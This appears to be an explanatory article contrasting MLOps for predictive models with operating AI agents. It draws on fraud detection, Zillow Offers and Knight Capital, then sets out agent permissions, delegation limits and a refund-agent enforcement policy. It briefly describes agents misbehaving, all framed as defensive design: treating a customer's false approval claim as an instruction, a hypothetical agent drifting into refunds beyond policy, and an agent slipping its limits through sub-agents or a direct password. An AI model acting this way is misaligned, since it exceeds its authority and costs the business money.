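# How managing AI agents differs from MLOps: systems that act and models that predict

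## What is MLOps, and what makes a system an AI agent?

MLOps (machine-learning operations) is the set of practices for developing, releasing, monitoring and retraining machine-learning models in production, meaning live use by customers or staff. The name copies DevOps, an earlier movement that brought the people who write software and the people who run it into one continuous process. MLOps developed around models that output a prediction, in the form of a probability, a category or a ranking, for a person or another program to use.

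An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is any function or service through which the agent can read or change something outside the model, such as an order database or a payment service. For example, a shop might use an agent to read complaints, look up orders and issue refunds, whereas a bank that scores card payments for fraud risk is using a predictive model.

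### A fraud score and its labels

When someone pays by card, the fraud model receives a description of the payment (the amount, the merchant, the country, the time since the last purchase) and returns a score that estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. A separate system decides what to do with the score. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, 2021) describes one that combines the score with rules written by fraud investigators. It then allows the payment, asks the customer for extra verification, blocks the payment or passes the case to an investigator.

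The MLOps loop starts with collecting and labelling data. A label records whether a past payment turned out to be fraudulent, and the model learns from payments that already have labels. These labels come from investigators and card issuers. Fraudulent examples are scarce, since fraud generally makes up less than 1% of transactions according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). They also arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that, on a working fraud system, only 1% of compromised cards had been stopped within an hour of the first fraud and only 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. Tax and colleagues point out that card issuers never report a fraud that was blocked, so the team may never learn whether the customer behind a blocked payment was honest.

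Engineers then run experiments in which they add features (inputs computed from the raw data, such as the number of purchases in the last hour), try different kinds of model and keep what predicts better. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work, based on interviews of 45 to 75 minutes each with 18 engineers from different organisations over the academic year 2021–22. The engineers worked in areas including finance, advertising, self-driving cars and chatbots. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and open calls in online MLOps communities, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. The study also describes practice as of 2022, and the systems it covers mostly make predictions.

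The researchers thought three properties decided whether a deployment went well. Velocity meant getting from an idea to a trained model quickly, sometimes within a day. Validation meant testing changes and throwing out bad ideas early, because errors do more harm once users see them. Versioning meant keeping many versions of models and datasets, so that a team could trace a bug or switch back. (The study's later published version, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), replaces validation with visibility.) These aims can conflict. One engineer's company made everyone use the same evaluation procedure, which slowed it down, but thought the delay was worthwhile: "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad."

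### Release in stages

Engineers first test a new version of the fraud model on labelled payments that were not used to train it, and compare its results with those of the version now in use. They also keep changing the test data. One interviewee and two colleagues reviewed a queue of failed predictions every week, and analysts then collected more data of the same sort. Raw accuracy is a poor measure when nearly every payment is legitimate, because a model that never flagged fraud would be right more than 99% of the time. A bank has to weigh the income it loses by refusing a good customer against the loss from a fraud it misses.

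Teams track versions in a model registry, a catalogue with one entry for each trained model. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraud in business deposits, describes a registry whose entries would hold a version number, training date, settings, performance figures and status ("shadow", "production" or "retired"). Each logged prediction would include the version number, so that someone investigating an old score could tell which model produced it. That registry has only been proposed, but model registries were already common in 2022.

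A new model with the status "shadow" scores live payments alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its scores. The team can compare the two sets of scores without customers noticing anything. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this standard practice at large transaction processors, but cites no survey to support the claim. The method is limited because people cannot react to a score that has no effect. Shankar and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, whose users never see the shadow recommendations and so never click on them. Likewise, a fraudster has no reason to change tactics when only the shadow model flags his payment.

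In a canary release, by contrast, the team uses the new model's predictions for a small share of real traffic, say 1% at first, and enlarges the share if nothing goes wrong. Companies usually have between one and four such stages, which they call by different names. Engineers review the results and authorise each move to the next stage. This can be slow, and one interviewee said that trying out a new feature takes more than three months.

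### Drift and retraining

The fraud model will get worse after release because the world it learned from changes. Drift is a change in the data, or in its relation to the outcome, that makes a model's predictions worse. Solozobov distinguishes three types. The payments may change, for instance when customers start buying more from abroad. The share of fraud may rise or fall. Or the link between a payment's features and fraud may change, as when criminals learn to imitate honest customers' purchases. In that last case the incoming data can look normal, and the team finds out only when the labels arrive.

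The engineers in the 2022 interviews worried little about slow, natural drift because they retrained their models frequently. Missing or corrupted data gave them more trouble, and so did false alarms. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate response. Late labels bothered them more. An engineer in finance said that feedback on his team's live predictions took at least two weeks to arrive and sometimes never came.

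Engineers retrain the model on fresh labelled data, then evaluate and release the new version like any other. Retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and none of the 18 reported a scientific method for choosing one. One team started each training run when the last one finished, every three or four hours. Practice seems to have changed little since. *When to Retrain* (2026) still describes most teams as relying on rules of thumb, such as retraining every night or whenever an alarm fires, and adds that the stale model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready. If the replacement is bad, the team goes back to an earlier or simpler version. Several teams also kept hand-written rules on top of the model. One company used a language model to suggest customer support replies, and its engineers filtered out any reply that mentioned a time of day because the model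 had no information about the opening hours.

### The parts of an AI agent

That chatbot could suggest a wrong reply, but it could not refund anyone. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software that helps run computer services. A copilot gives advice, which a human judges and carries out, while an operational agent pursues the goal itself through repeated observation and tool use.

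There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The framework is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that want to deploy agents. According to the framework, agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. It concentrates on agents built around generative models, chiefly large language models, but notes that software agents running on fixed rules are much older. An agent built around a generative model has eight parts, which the table illustrates with a refund agent in an online shop. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes the customer-support agent on which this example is based, which starts with a system prompt, the company's policy documents and tools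 for order lookup and refunds.

| Part | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | A language model that interprets the complaint and picks the next step |
| Instructions | A standing text (the system prompt) with the agent's role and limits |
| Memory | The conversation so far, perhaps notes on earlier cases |
| Planning | Breaking the request into steps |
| Tools | Order lookup, policy search, refund service |
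| Protocols | Shared formats for reaching tools and other agents, such as the Model Context Protocol |
| Controls | Access rights, automatic checks, human approvals |
| Logs | A record of each step and its result |

Only the model and its training resemble what a fraud team looks after, and the shop usually buys the model from someone else. The other parts are ordinary software and text.

### One refund, from request to payment

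A customer writes that a product arrived defective and asks for her money back. The software around the model sends the model this message, the instructions and a list of available tools. The model can then produce a short structured text that names a tool and the values to send to it, since it cannot open a database itself. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Most current agents alternate between reasoning and acting in this way.

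*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative log of such a refund. The log divides the work among several agents, but a single agent would go through much the same steps. The agent first plans to check the policy, call the refund service and verify the result. The policy check finds that the customer is eligible for a refund of 1,299 because the product was defective. The agent uses these details to write a call to the refund service. Any controls on payments, such as an upper limit or required human approval, apply at this point. If the call passes, the service executes it and the money leaves the shop's account. The agent then checks the refund's status to confirm that the payment went through, and replies to the customer.

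In the printed log, the first payment attempt fails 0.67 seconds after the plan. The policy step had labelled a field "reason" instead of "refund reason code", so the refund service rejected the call. The mistake was harmless because it was a formatting error. The service could have accepted a correctly formatted request for the wrong amount.

A trace is the complete step-by-step record of one run, including its inputs, tool calls, results and outputs. For the fraud model, a log line with the payment, the score and the model version records most of what happened. An agent may take different steps to reach the same refund each time, and its final answer to the customer shows little about those steps.

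### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes two aspects of how powerful an agent is, its action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Permission to read an order record gives an agent a smaller action-space than permission to alter it, and access to a sealed test environment gives it a smaller one than access to the company's own systems or someone else's. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides its own steps without human involvement. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and when a person has to step in.

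Suppose the shop runs a second agent, which investigates why parcels go missing. It can search order records, tracking data and old complaints in any order, and nobody approves its steps, but its tools can only read data. It therefore has a lot of autonomy and a narrow action-space. The refund agent can alter orders and send money, but its instructions prescribe every step and an employee confirms each payment, so it has little autonomy and a broader action-space. If the shop now tells the refund agent to use its own judgement and drops the confirmation, the agent's autonomy increases but its action-space stays the same. Taking away the refund tool would shrink its action-space, even if the agent still planned freely.

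IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the lowest level of agent autonomy, a human approves every action. At the second, the human and agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest, a human only observes and perhaps audits afterwards. Most business systems, according to IMDA, mix fixed rules with some autonomy. Agents also differ in the range of actions they can take. At one extreme, an agent that can use a whole computer with a browser can do nearly anything a person could do at that keyboard, and no one has listed its actions in advance.

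### MLOps, LLMOps and AgentOps

LLMOps and AgentOps are newer terms than MLOps. LLMOps adapts MLOps to applications built on large language models. Few organisations train these models from scratch. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), engineers often revise a prompt, a collection of documents for the model to draw on, or the graph that connects several agents between releases. AgentOps means the practices for operating AI agents. Wang and colleagues reserve a similar term, AgenticOps, for agents that maintain other systems, such as an agent that diagnoses a server failure.

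The boundaries between MLOps, LLMOps and AgentOps are not settled. The scheme just mentioned counts agent graphs as LLMOps, whereas Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, treat AgentOps as a further layer that extends MLOps and LLMOps without replacing either, and consider it less mature and less standardised than both. Biswas and colleagues see a more fundamental break, at least for agents that keep learning after release.

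Much of the writing on all three comes from companies with something to sell. Shankar and colleagues found that knowledge of MLOps was scattered across white papers, anecdotes and opinion pieces, and that many startups had formed around it. Research on agents is even thinner, and Wang and colleagues call it sparse. Their table compares 17 monitoring tools, many of them commercial products, by the functions they offer, not by how many failures each one catches. Even IMDA's framework rests partly on feedback from more than 60 companies and on case studies from firms such as Google, Tencent and Workday. These firms have first-hand experience, but they also have reasons to present their work favorably.

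## What changes when a system acts instead of predicting?

The fraud model is a function *f* that takes a payment *x* and returns a score *f*(*x*). A separate rule turns the score into an action, such as blocking every payment that scores above 0.9, and the bank can change that threshold without changing the model. The team evaluates the model by comparing each score with the true label *y* and averaging the errors over many payments. The standard theory assumes that the payments come from a fixed distribution, whichever model scores them. Under that assumption, a wrong score for one payment doesn't affect the next.

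An agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) represents one run as a sequence (*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ), in which each *s* is a state of the system and each *a* is an action. If *a*₁ was a refund, the customer already has the money in state *s*₁, when the agent chooses *a*₂. The agent's choices therefore affect its later inputs, and the loss is defined over the whole run.

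Finding the wrong step in an agent's run is harder than finding a wrong score from a model. An engineer can check a fraud score against its label, but a policy lookup has no label, and its quality depends on how it affects the rest of the run. The survey uses a definition from earlier work, in which a step is the anomaly if correcting it would turn a failed run into a successful one. In the refund log described earlier, that step was the policy check with the wrong field name, even though the error appeared only at the payment.

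Wang and colleagues consider this definition too narrow, because a run can finish normally and still give a wrong answer. Judging a run by its final state can also miss the effects of earlier steps. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, detects the error, and then refunds the right one, the complaint is settled but the shop has paid twice.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong step spoils the run. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. To finish 90% of its 50-step runs, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right. A model that classifies 99% of payments correctly also makes about one mistake in 100, but that mistake doesn't affect the other 99 payments.

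The calculation is only a rough guide, because agents can recover from errors. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the success rate is about 90%. But noticing a mistake only helps if the agent can still repair it. A rejected call delays the agent by a second or two, but money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

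Errors can also be correlated. In an extreme case, an agent makes no mistakes in 99% of its runs and gets every step wrong in the remaining 1%. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and 99% of its runs succeed, however long they are. In a milder case, an agent misreads one clause of the returns policy. It gives most customers the right answer, but gives the wrong one to everyone whose case depends on that clause. With correlated errors, more runs finish without mistakes than the formula predicts, but the failures come in batches.

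One error can also cause the next. An agent that copies the wrong order number will read the wrong record, check the wrong purchase date and perhaps refuse a valid refund. When errors carry forward like this, a 99% success rate measured on steps that each started from a correct state overstates how well the agent will do over a long run. A team that wants to know how often its agent succeeds has to test complete runs.

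### Predictions that change their own data

The contrast so far depends on the assumption that predictions don't affect the world. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when they do. In its example, a bank estimates a loan applicant's risk of default and charges risky applicants a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes repayment harder, so the prediction helps cause the default. Traffic forecasts that redirect drivers and recommendations that alter people's tastes also affect the outcomes they predict.

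To describe this, the paper replaces the fixed distribution *D* with *D*(θ), the distribution of data that results when the bank uses a model with parameters θ to make its decisions. The bank should then judge a model by its performative risk, the paper's term for the model's average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. Each ordinary retraining instead finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. Deploying the new model changes the data again, which engineers who don't know about the effect see only as drift.

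A version of the paper's coin-flip example with made-up loan figures illustrates this. Suppose 70% of a bank's riskier applicants would default if the bank treated everyone alike, and each percentage point the model predicts above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. The first model predicts 70%. The bank raises its interest rates accordingly, and 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, both figures settle at 75%. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, even though the bank's own pricing caused five percentage points of the default rate. Retraining no longer changes the model, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability.

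A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk either. In this example, the model with the lowest average squared error predicts a default rate of 83%, and the actual rate is 77%. The overestimate raises the default rate, which makes the outcome more one-sided and so easier to predict. A team that cared only about prediction error would therefore have a reason to push more of its riskier customers into default.

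Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining may not converge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still describes low sensitivity of the data to the model as the standard requirement. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this requirement for algorithms that update continually and do almost as well in the long run as the best single model chosen in hindsight. These results concern stability, so a bank could still reach a stable point that is bad for its customers.

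A predictor used to make decisions can therefore change the data it later receives, much as an agent does. Perdomo and colleagues point out that any such problem can be rewritten as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy from the results of its actions. The remaining difference is mostly timing. The lending model scores an applicant once, and the consequences appear months later in the data for its successor. An agent encounters the consequences at its next step, before anyone has reviewed or retrained anything.

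### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, had published automatic estimates of home values since 2006. In February 2021 it announced that the estimate, known as the Zestimate, would also serve as an initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities (Zillow, 2021). More than 500,000 homes were eligible, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). The model still only estimated values, but its estimate was now the first step of a purchase. If an owner accepted the offer, Zillow sent an inspector, paid for the home, made light repairs and put it back on the market.

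Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its stock of unsold homes rose from 3,142 to 9,790 over the quarter, according to GeekWire. Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of these homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, closed its home-buying business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had been far less predictable than the company had expected.

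Late labels, which annoyed the engineers in the 2022 interviews, cost Zillow money. The company learned what a home was worth only when it sold the home, and it was buying three for every one it sold. Selection may have added to the problem. An owner who knows about a damp cellar is more likely to accept a generous offer than one whose house is worth more than the estimate, so a model can be accurate on average over all homes and still overprice the ones the company buys. The deployed model then shapes its own data, although Zillow did not give this as a reason for its losses.

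The cause is in dispute. Investors have sued the company, and court orders attached to its petition to the US Supreme Court summarise their allegations (Zillow, 2026). According to the investors, offers originally came from an algorithm with input from human pricing analysts. Then, to catch up with its competitors, Zillow started a programme called "Project Ketchup", in which purchasing managers raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow also cut contractors' rates, contractors turned work down, and unrenovated homes piled up. On appeal, Zillow argued that it first revealed the manual increases in November 2021, after the period covered by the suit.

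No court has decided whether Zillow misled anyone. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's petition, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice by WLF, a legal group that had supported the company. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027.

If the investors are right, much of the fault lay in the rule that managers added to the estimate. An investigator can check this because the estimate and the rule were separate. A refund agent, by contrast, may choose an amount and issue the payment in one tool call. Unless its designers make it record an estimate first, an investigator has no estimate to compare the payment with.

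Zillow's purchases were also slow. An owner had to accept each offer and an inspector had to visit before Zillow paid. The company still lost hundreds of millions of dollars because nobody stopped the buying in time.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more in 45 minutes than Zillow wrote down in that quarter, and Knight's software contained no learned model. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

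The software was an order router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test Power Peg again.

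In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old trading function. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders once a customer's order had been filled. The router generated millions of child orders from 212 customer orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

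From about 8 a.m., before trading started, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading started, the engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran Power Peg as well, and the losses grew.

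The SEC had already adopted a rule for such cases, the market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to the markets must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, is wrong in price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

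Knight's limits did not stop the trading. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alarm and did not show the limits, so anyone watching it had to remember them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

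The market-access rule applies to an order regardless of whether it came from a trader, a bug or a neural network. A shop could put similar limits on its refund agent by blocking any payment over a certain amount, any second payment for the same order, and any payment that would push the day's total over a fixed cap. None of these checks requires understanding the agent's reasoning. They work well because an order or a refund has few fields and a program can compare each with a number. It would be much harder for a program to check whether an e-mail to a customer promises something the shop cannot deliver.

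### Which differences are new?

The older systems had many of the properties that people now associate with agents.

| | Fraud model with automatic blocking | Zillow Offers | Knight's router | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One decision per payment | An inspection before each purchase | Millions of orders in 45 minutes | A few steps per complaint |
| Repairing a mistake | Let the customer pay again | Resell the home, perhaps at a loss | Trade out of the position at market prices | Ask for the money back |
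| Possible actions | Allow, verify, block, refer | Offer a price for a home | Send stock orders | Any series of calls to its tools, including free text |
| What sets its behaviour | Training data and a threshold | An algorithm and the people who adjust it | Program code | A trained model, written instructions and the text it reads |

Speed, reversibility and reach are differences of degree. Knight's router acted far faster than a language model, which needs time to generate each step. Its trades also affected people with no connection to Knight. According to the SEC, they made up more than half the trading in 37 stocks while the price moved by over 10%. A mistaken house purchase is harder to reverse than a mistaken refund. Because reversibility varies so much between actions, it is a better basis for a system's permissions than whether the system is called an agent. Even the sequential structure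 has precedents, such as programs that learn a policy for bidding in auctions.

The open-ended choice of action is new with agents. Knight's router could do enormous damage, but only by sending stock orders, so a rule-maker could list in advance the ways an order can be wrong. The refund agent in the table's last column is also fairly constrained, because the shop decides which tools it gets. But it can still look up another customer's order, quote from it in a reply, or offer a discount that no policy mentions. Each call is permitted, but the combination may be unacceptable. Nobody could test every combination of actions available to an agent that controls a browser.

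Using natural language to set the behaviour of a system that acts is also new. Knight's engineers could in principle have read the code on the eighth server and worked out what it would do, but nobody can tell from an instruction such as "be generous with loyal customers" how much money an agent will give away. Someone in the complaints department can rewrite that instruction in a minute, and the payments may change without a code release. The model also receives customers' messages as text, alongside the shop's instructions. If a customer writes that the manager has already approved a refund, the agent may treat that claim as an instruction rather than as data.

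Language models that only draft text share this second property, but a person normally reads the draft before anything happens. Older software agents act without that review, but they follow fixed rules written in code. The agents discussed here have the second property and also act without review, and the controls that worked for software like Knight's cover only part of their behavior.

### Is a new discipline necessary?

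Biswas and colleagues argue that MLOps and LLMOps assume bounded behaviour, fixed evaluation criteria and clear checkpoints for deploying new versions, and that an agent that keeps learning from its work fits none of these assumptions. In their example, a customer-support agent called Alice handles thousands of complaints and gradually starts to offer partial refunds and goodwill gestures not covered by company policy. Her system prompt has not changed, so the team cannot tell from the version number what she now does. Bob, a logistics agent, has learned to put efficiency first, and the two begin to give conflicting recommendations.

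Their CHANGE framework names six capabilities that a platform for operating such agents would need:

- **Contextualize**: store snapshots of what an agent has learned, with version numbers, so that operators can trace how a habit arose.
- **Harmonize**: have agents share summaries of their reasoning, so that conflicts show up early.
- **Anticipate**: run a copy of the agent in a sealed environment on unfamiliar cases before its behaviour drifts too far.
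- **Negotiate**: let an agent ask a supervisor for more freedom in a particular case, and widen its limits if such cases go well.
- **Generate**: let an agent propose a new tool and validate it in a test environment before the live system uses it.
- **Evolve**: check periodically whether the agent still serves the company's aims, and if not, pass on the useful part of its experience to a successor.

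Nobody has yet shown that this works better than existing practice. Biswas and colleagues suggest simulations that could test it but leave them to future work. Their argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent learns after release. A refund agent that starts each conversation with the same model, the same instructions and an empty memory does not become an agent like Alice, however many complaints it handles. Its team has a clear checkpoint whenever it changes one of those parts. The criticism is much stronger for an agent that keeps notes from one case to the next, because its behaviour can change between checkpoints.

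The framework also departs less from MLOps than its presentation suggests. Versioned snapshots, tests in a separate environment and staged introduction of new tools are familiar methods applied to new objects. MLOps probably never assumed predictable behaviour either. Engineers in the 2022 interviews retrained some models every few hours and kept older versions ready because they expected surprises.

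A second view treats AgentOps as an extension of MLOps. The team keeps its versioning, evaluation and monitoring, and adds what the agent's tools and permissions require. LLMOps is a precedent, which Cinà and colleagues call a "customization" of MLOps for large language models. Wang and colleagues call for new operating methods designed for agents, which sounds closer to Biswas, but they compare agents mainly with conventional online services, so they leave open how much MLOps already covers. They take their four stages (monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution) from traditional operations.

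The Knight case suggests that the change is smaller and that running agents is mostly ordinary software engineering and access management. According to the SEC, Knight could have prevented the disaster by having a second person check the installation, testing the old code in 2005, or having a procedure for acting on the warning e-mails. Limits connected to the router would have contained the loss. An agent with access to payments needs all of these precautions, and a company that lacks them will gain little from a framework for harmonising its agents.

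This answer does not address how good the agent's decisions are within the limits. Access management can ensure that an agent never refunds more than $200, but it cannot establish whether the agent should have refunded this customer $150, or how often it gets such cases wrong after someone has edited its instructions. To find out, the shop has to collect cases, run the agent on them, judge the results and repeat this after each change, which is close to what a fraud team does with a new model. For agents that do not learn between releases, the extension view therefore seems the best supported of the three, provided that the extension includes hard limits of the kind Knight lacked. Bank regulators have been more cautious and excluded agentic AI from their guidance on models.

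## How is an agent's authority limited?

The fraud model needs access to payment data, which the bank has to keep safe. It doesn't need permission to block payments, because a separate system does that. The refund agent needs permission to issue refunds as well as access to data. The shop has to decide which orders the agent may refund, up to what amount and for how long. These decisions set the agent's authority scope, meaning the actions, data, amounts and time period for which it has permission.

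To enforce such a scope, the shop's systems must identify the agent making a request and check the request before it takes effect.

### A separate identity for each agent

Programs often log in to other systems through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. According to SC Media, a computer security trade publication, service accounts suit stable, long-running programs with predictable needs. The fraud model fits that description because it reads the same tables for every payment, but an agent's needs vary from task to task. If the shop adds permissions to the agent's account whenever a task requires them and never removes any, the agent ends up with far more authority than its current task needs.

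Sharing an account causes a different problem. Suppose the refund agent and the agent that looks for missing parcels both log in as "customer service". The log then shows that someone changed an order, but not which agent did it. The shop also cannot block one agent's access without blocking the other's.

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically (for instance, with a secret key that no other program holds). The company should tie this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. It should keep a central register of all its agents and their permissions. Some agents exist for only part of one task, so a yearly audit is not enough to keep the register complete. SC Media recommends registering each agent when it is created.

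### Least privilege

An identity lets the shop recognize the agent but does not limit what the agent can do. The limits usually start with the principle of least privilege, which is that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent needs to look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to see the payroll or change prices. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that already has the current software documentation and so may not need to search the web.

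Read access is usually safer than write access, since an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. If an agent needs to write, the shop can limit what it can change. An agent that marks orders as refunded could have write access to the whole order database, or a tool that changes one field of one order. The tool takes more work to build, but a mistake with it affects only one customer.

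Read access has its own risks, especially for an agent that can also send messages, because it could give one customer's address to another. Stability Solutions, a blockchain software company, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, it had those agents compile a separate dataset of selected information for its first public-facing agent.

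Limits on amount, rate and time restrict the damage from actions the agent is allowed to take. Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $200 per refund and issue 10 refunds an hour. If it starts making mistakes at 6 p.m. and nobody notices until 8 a.m., it can pay out 14 × 10 × $200 = $28,000. With a daily cap of $5,000 that resets at midnight, it could still pay out $10,000, because the 14 hours span two days.

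Time limits also apply to credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens a program uses to prove that it has permission. The shop could issue a token when a case opens and let it expire when the case closes, or after 15 minutes. If the token ends up in a log file, whoever finds it the next day cannot use it. Long tasks need a new token from time to time, which lets the shop check whether the agent should still have the permission. Credentials that nobody remembers to remove also expire, but in an emergency the shop needs to revoke credentials at once.

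Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a payroll agent that combines several of these limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation for that run only. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for mandatory contributions, the limits on expense claims and a maximum for the total bank transfer, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details never leave this hardware, so the agent works with reference numbers and cannot reveal them.

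### Acting on someone else's behalf

Many agents work for several people with different permissions. A company might have one agent that answers questions from all its employees, and that agent needs access to salary records to help the payroll staff. If the company checks only the agent's permissions, a junior salesman can ask the agent for his manager's salary and get an answer, even though he could not open the records himself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

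The solution is to let the agent take an action only if both the agent and the user making the request are permitted to take it. IMDA gives a similar rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The company should also record who delegated what authority.

The refund agent is a slightly different case because customers have no permission to issue refunds, so the overlap between their permissions and the agent's would be empty. The agent gets its authority to pay from the shop. The customer's login only determines which orders the agent can look at and refund.

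An agent can also delegate to another agent. The refund agent might start a sub-agent to search the returns policy. A sub-agent should receive no more authority than its parent, because otherwise the parent could get around its own limits. If the refund agent can pay only $200 but can start a sub-agent that can pay $1,000, its real limit is $1,000. The sub-agent that searches the returns policy should receive much less authority than the refund agent, since it only needs to read policy documents.

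A spending cap has to apply to an agent and its sub-agents together. If a refund agent with a daily cap of $5,000 starts ten sub-agents, each with the same cap, the sub-agents can spend $50,000 a day, even though none has more authority than its parent. IMDA recommends making permissions non-transferable, so a sub-agent should get a new, narrower token instead of its parent's, and the log should show which of the two acted. According to IMDA, current login systems handle delegation between agents poorly because their designers usually assumed a single, unique user.

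### A policy for the refund agent

A policy enforcement point is a component outside the model, placed between the agent and its tools, that allows or refuses each action according to fixed rules. When the agent calls a refund service, for example, the enforcement point receives the call first and checks it against those rules.

Here is a small policy for the refund agent. The enforcement point checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first that matches.

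| Rule | Requested action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund an order that has already had a refund | Refuse |
| 2 | Refund more than the customer paid | Refuse |
| 3 | Make a refund that takes the day's total above $5,000 | Refuse |
| 4 | Read the order in the open case | Allow |
| 5 | Refund up to $200 for that order to the original card | Allow |
| 6 | Refund more than $200 for that order to the original card | Send to an employee |
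| 7 | Anything else | Refuse |

A customer reports that her $120 lamp arrived broken, and the agent requests a $120 refund to her original card. The first three rules do not apply because the order has had no earlier refund, she paid $120, and the day's total so far is $1,900. Rule 4 does not apply either, because it concerns reading. Rule 5 matches, so the refund goes through.

A customer who bought a kettle for $60 writes that the manager promised him $150 for his trouble. The agent accepts the claim and requests a $150 refund. The enforcement point refuses the call under Rule 2 because the shop's records show a payment of $60. It returns the reason to the agent, which can then offer $60 or pass the complaint to an employee.

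A customer wants to return a damaged sofa that cost $640, and the agent requests a full refund. No rule prohibits the refund, but the amount is too high for rule 5, so rule 6 sends the request to an employee. No money is paid before the employee decides. How carefully employees make such decisions is a separate problem.

The policy works only if the enforcement point gets its facts from the shop's records. If it used a purchase price supplied by the agent, the agent could authorise a $150 payment by writing that the kettle had cost $150. The daily total also has to be right when several requests arrive at once. If the total is $4,850 and two agents each request $150, each request looks acceptable on its own, so the enforcement point has to add the first $150 to the total before it checks the second request.

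The agent must also have no way to reach the refund service except through the enforcement point. If it knows the service's password, it can send a request directly and bypass the policy. The enforcement point, not the agent, should therefore hold the password.

The policy cannot determine whether a refund within the limits is deserved, but it limits the shop's losses, because the agent cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day even if it accepts every customer's claim.

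### Why a prompt is not enough

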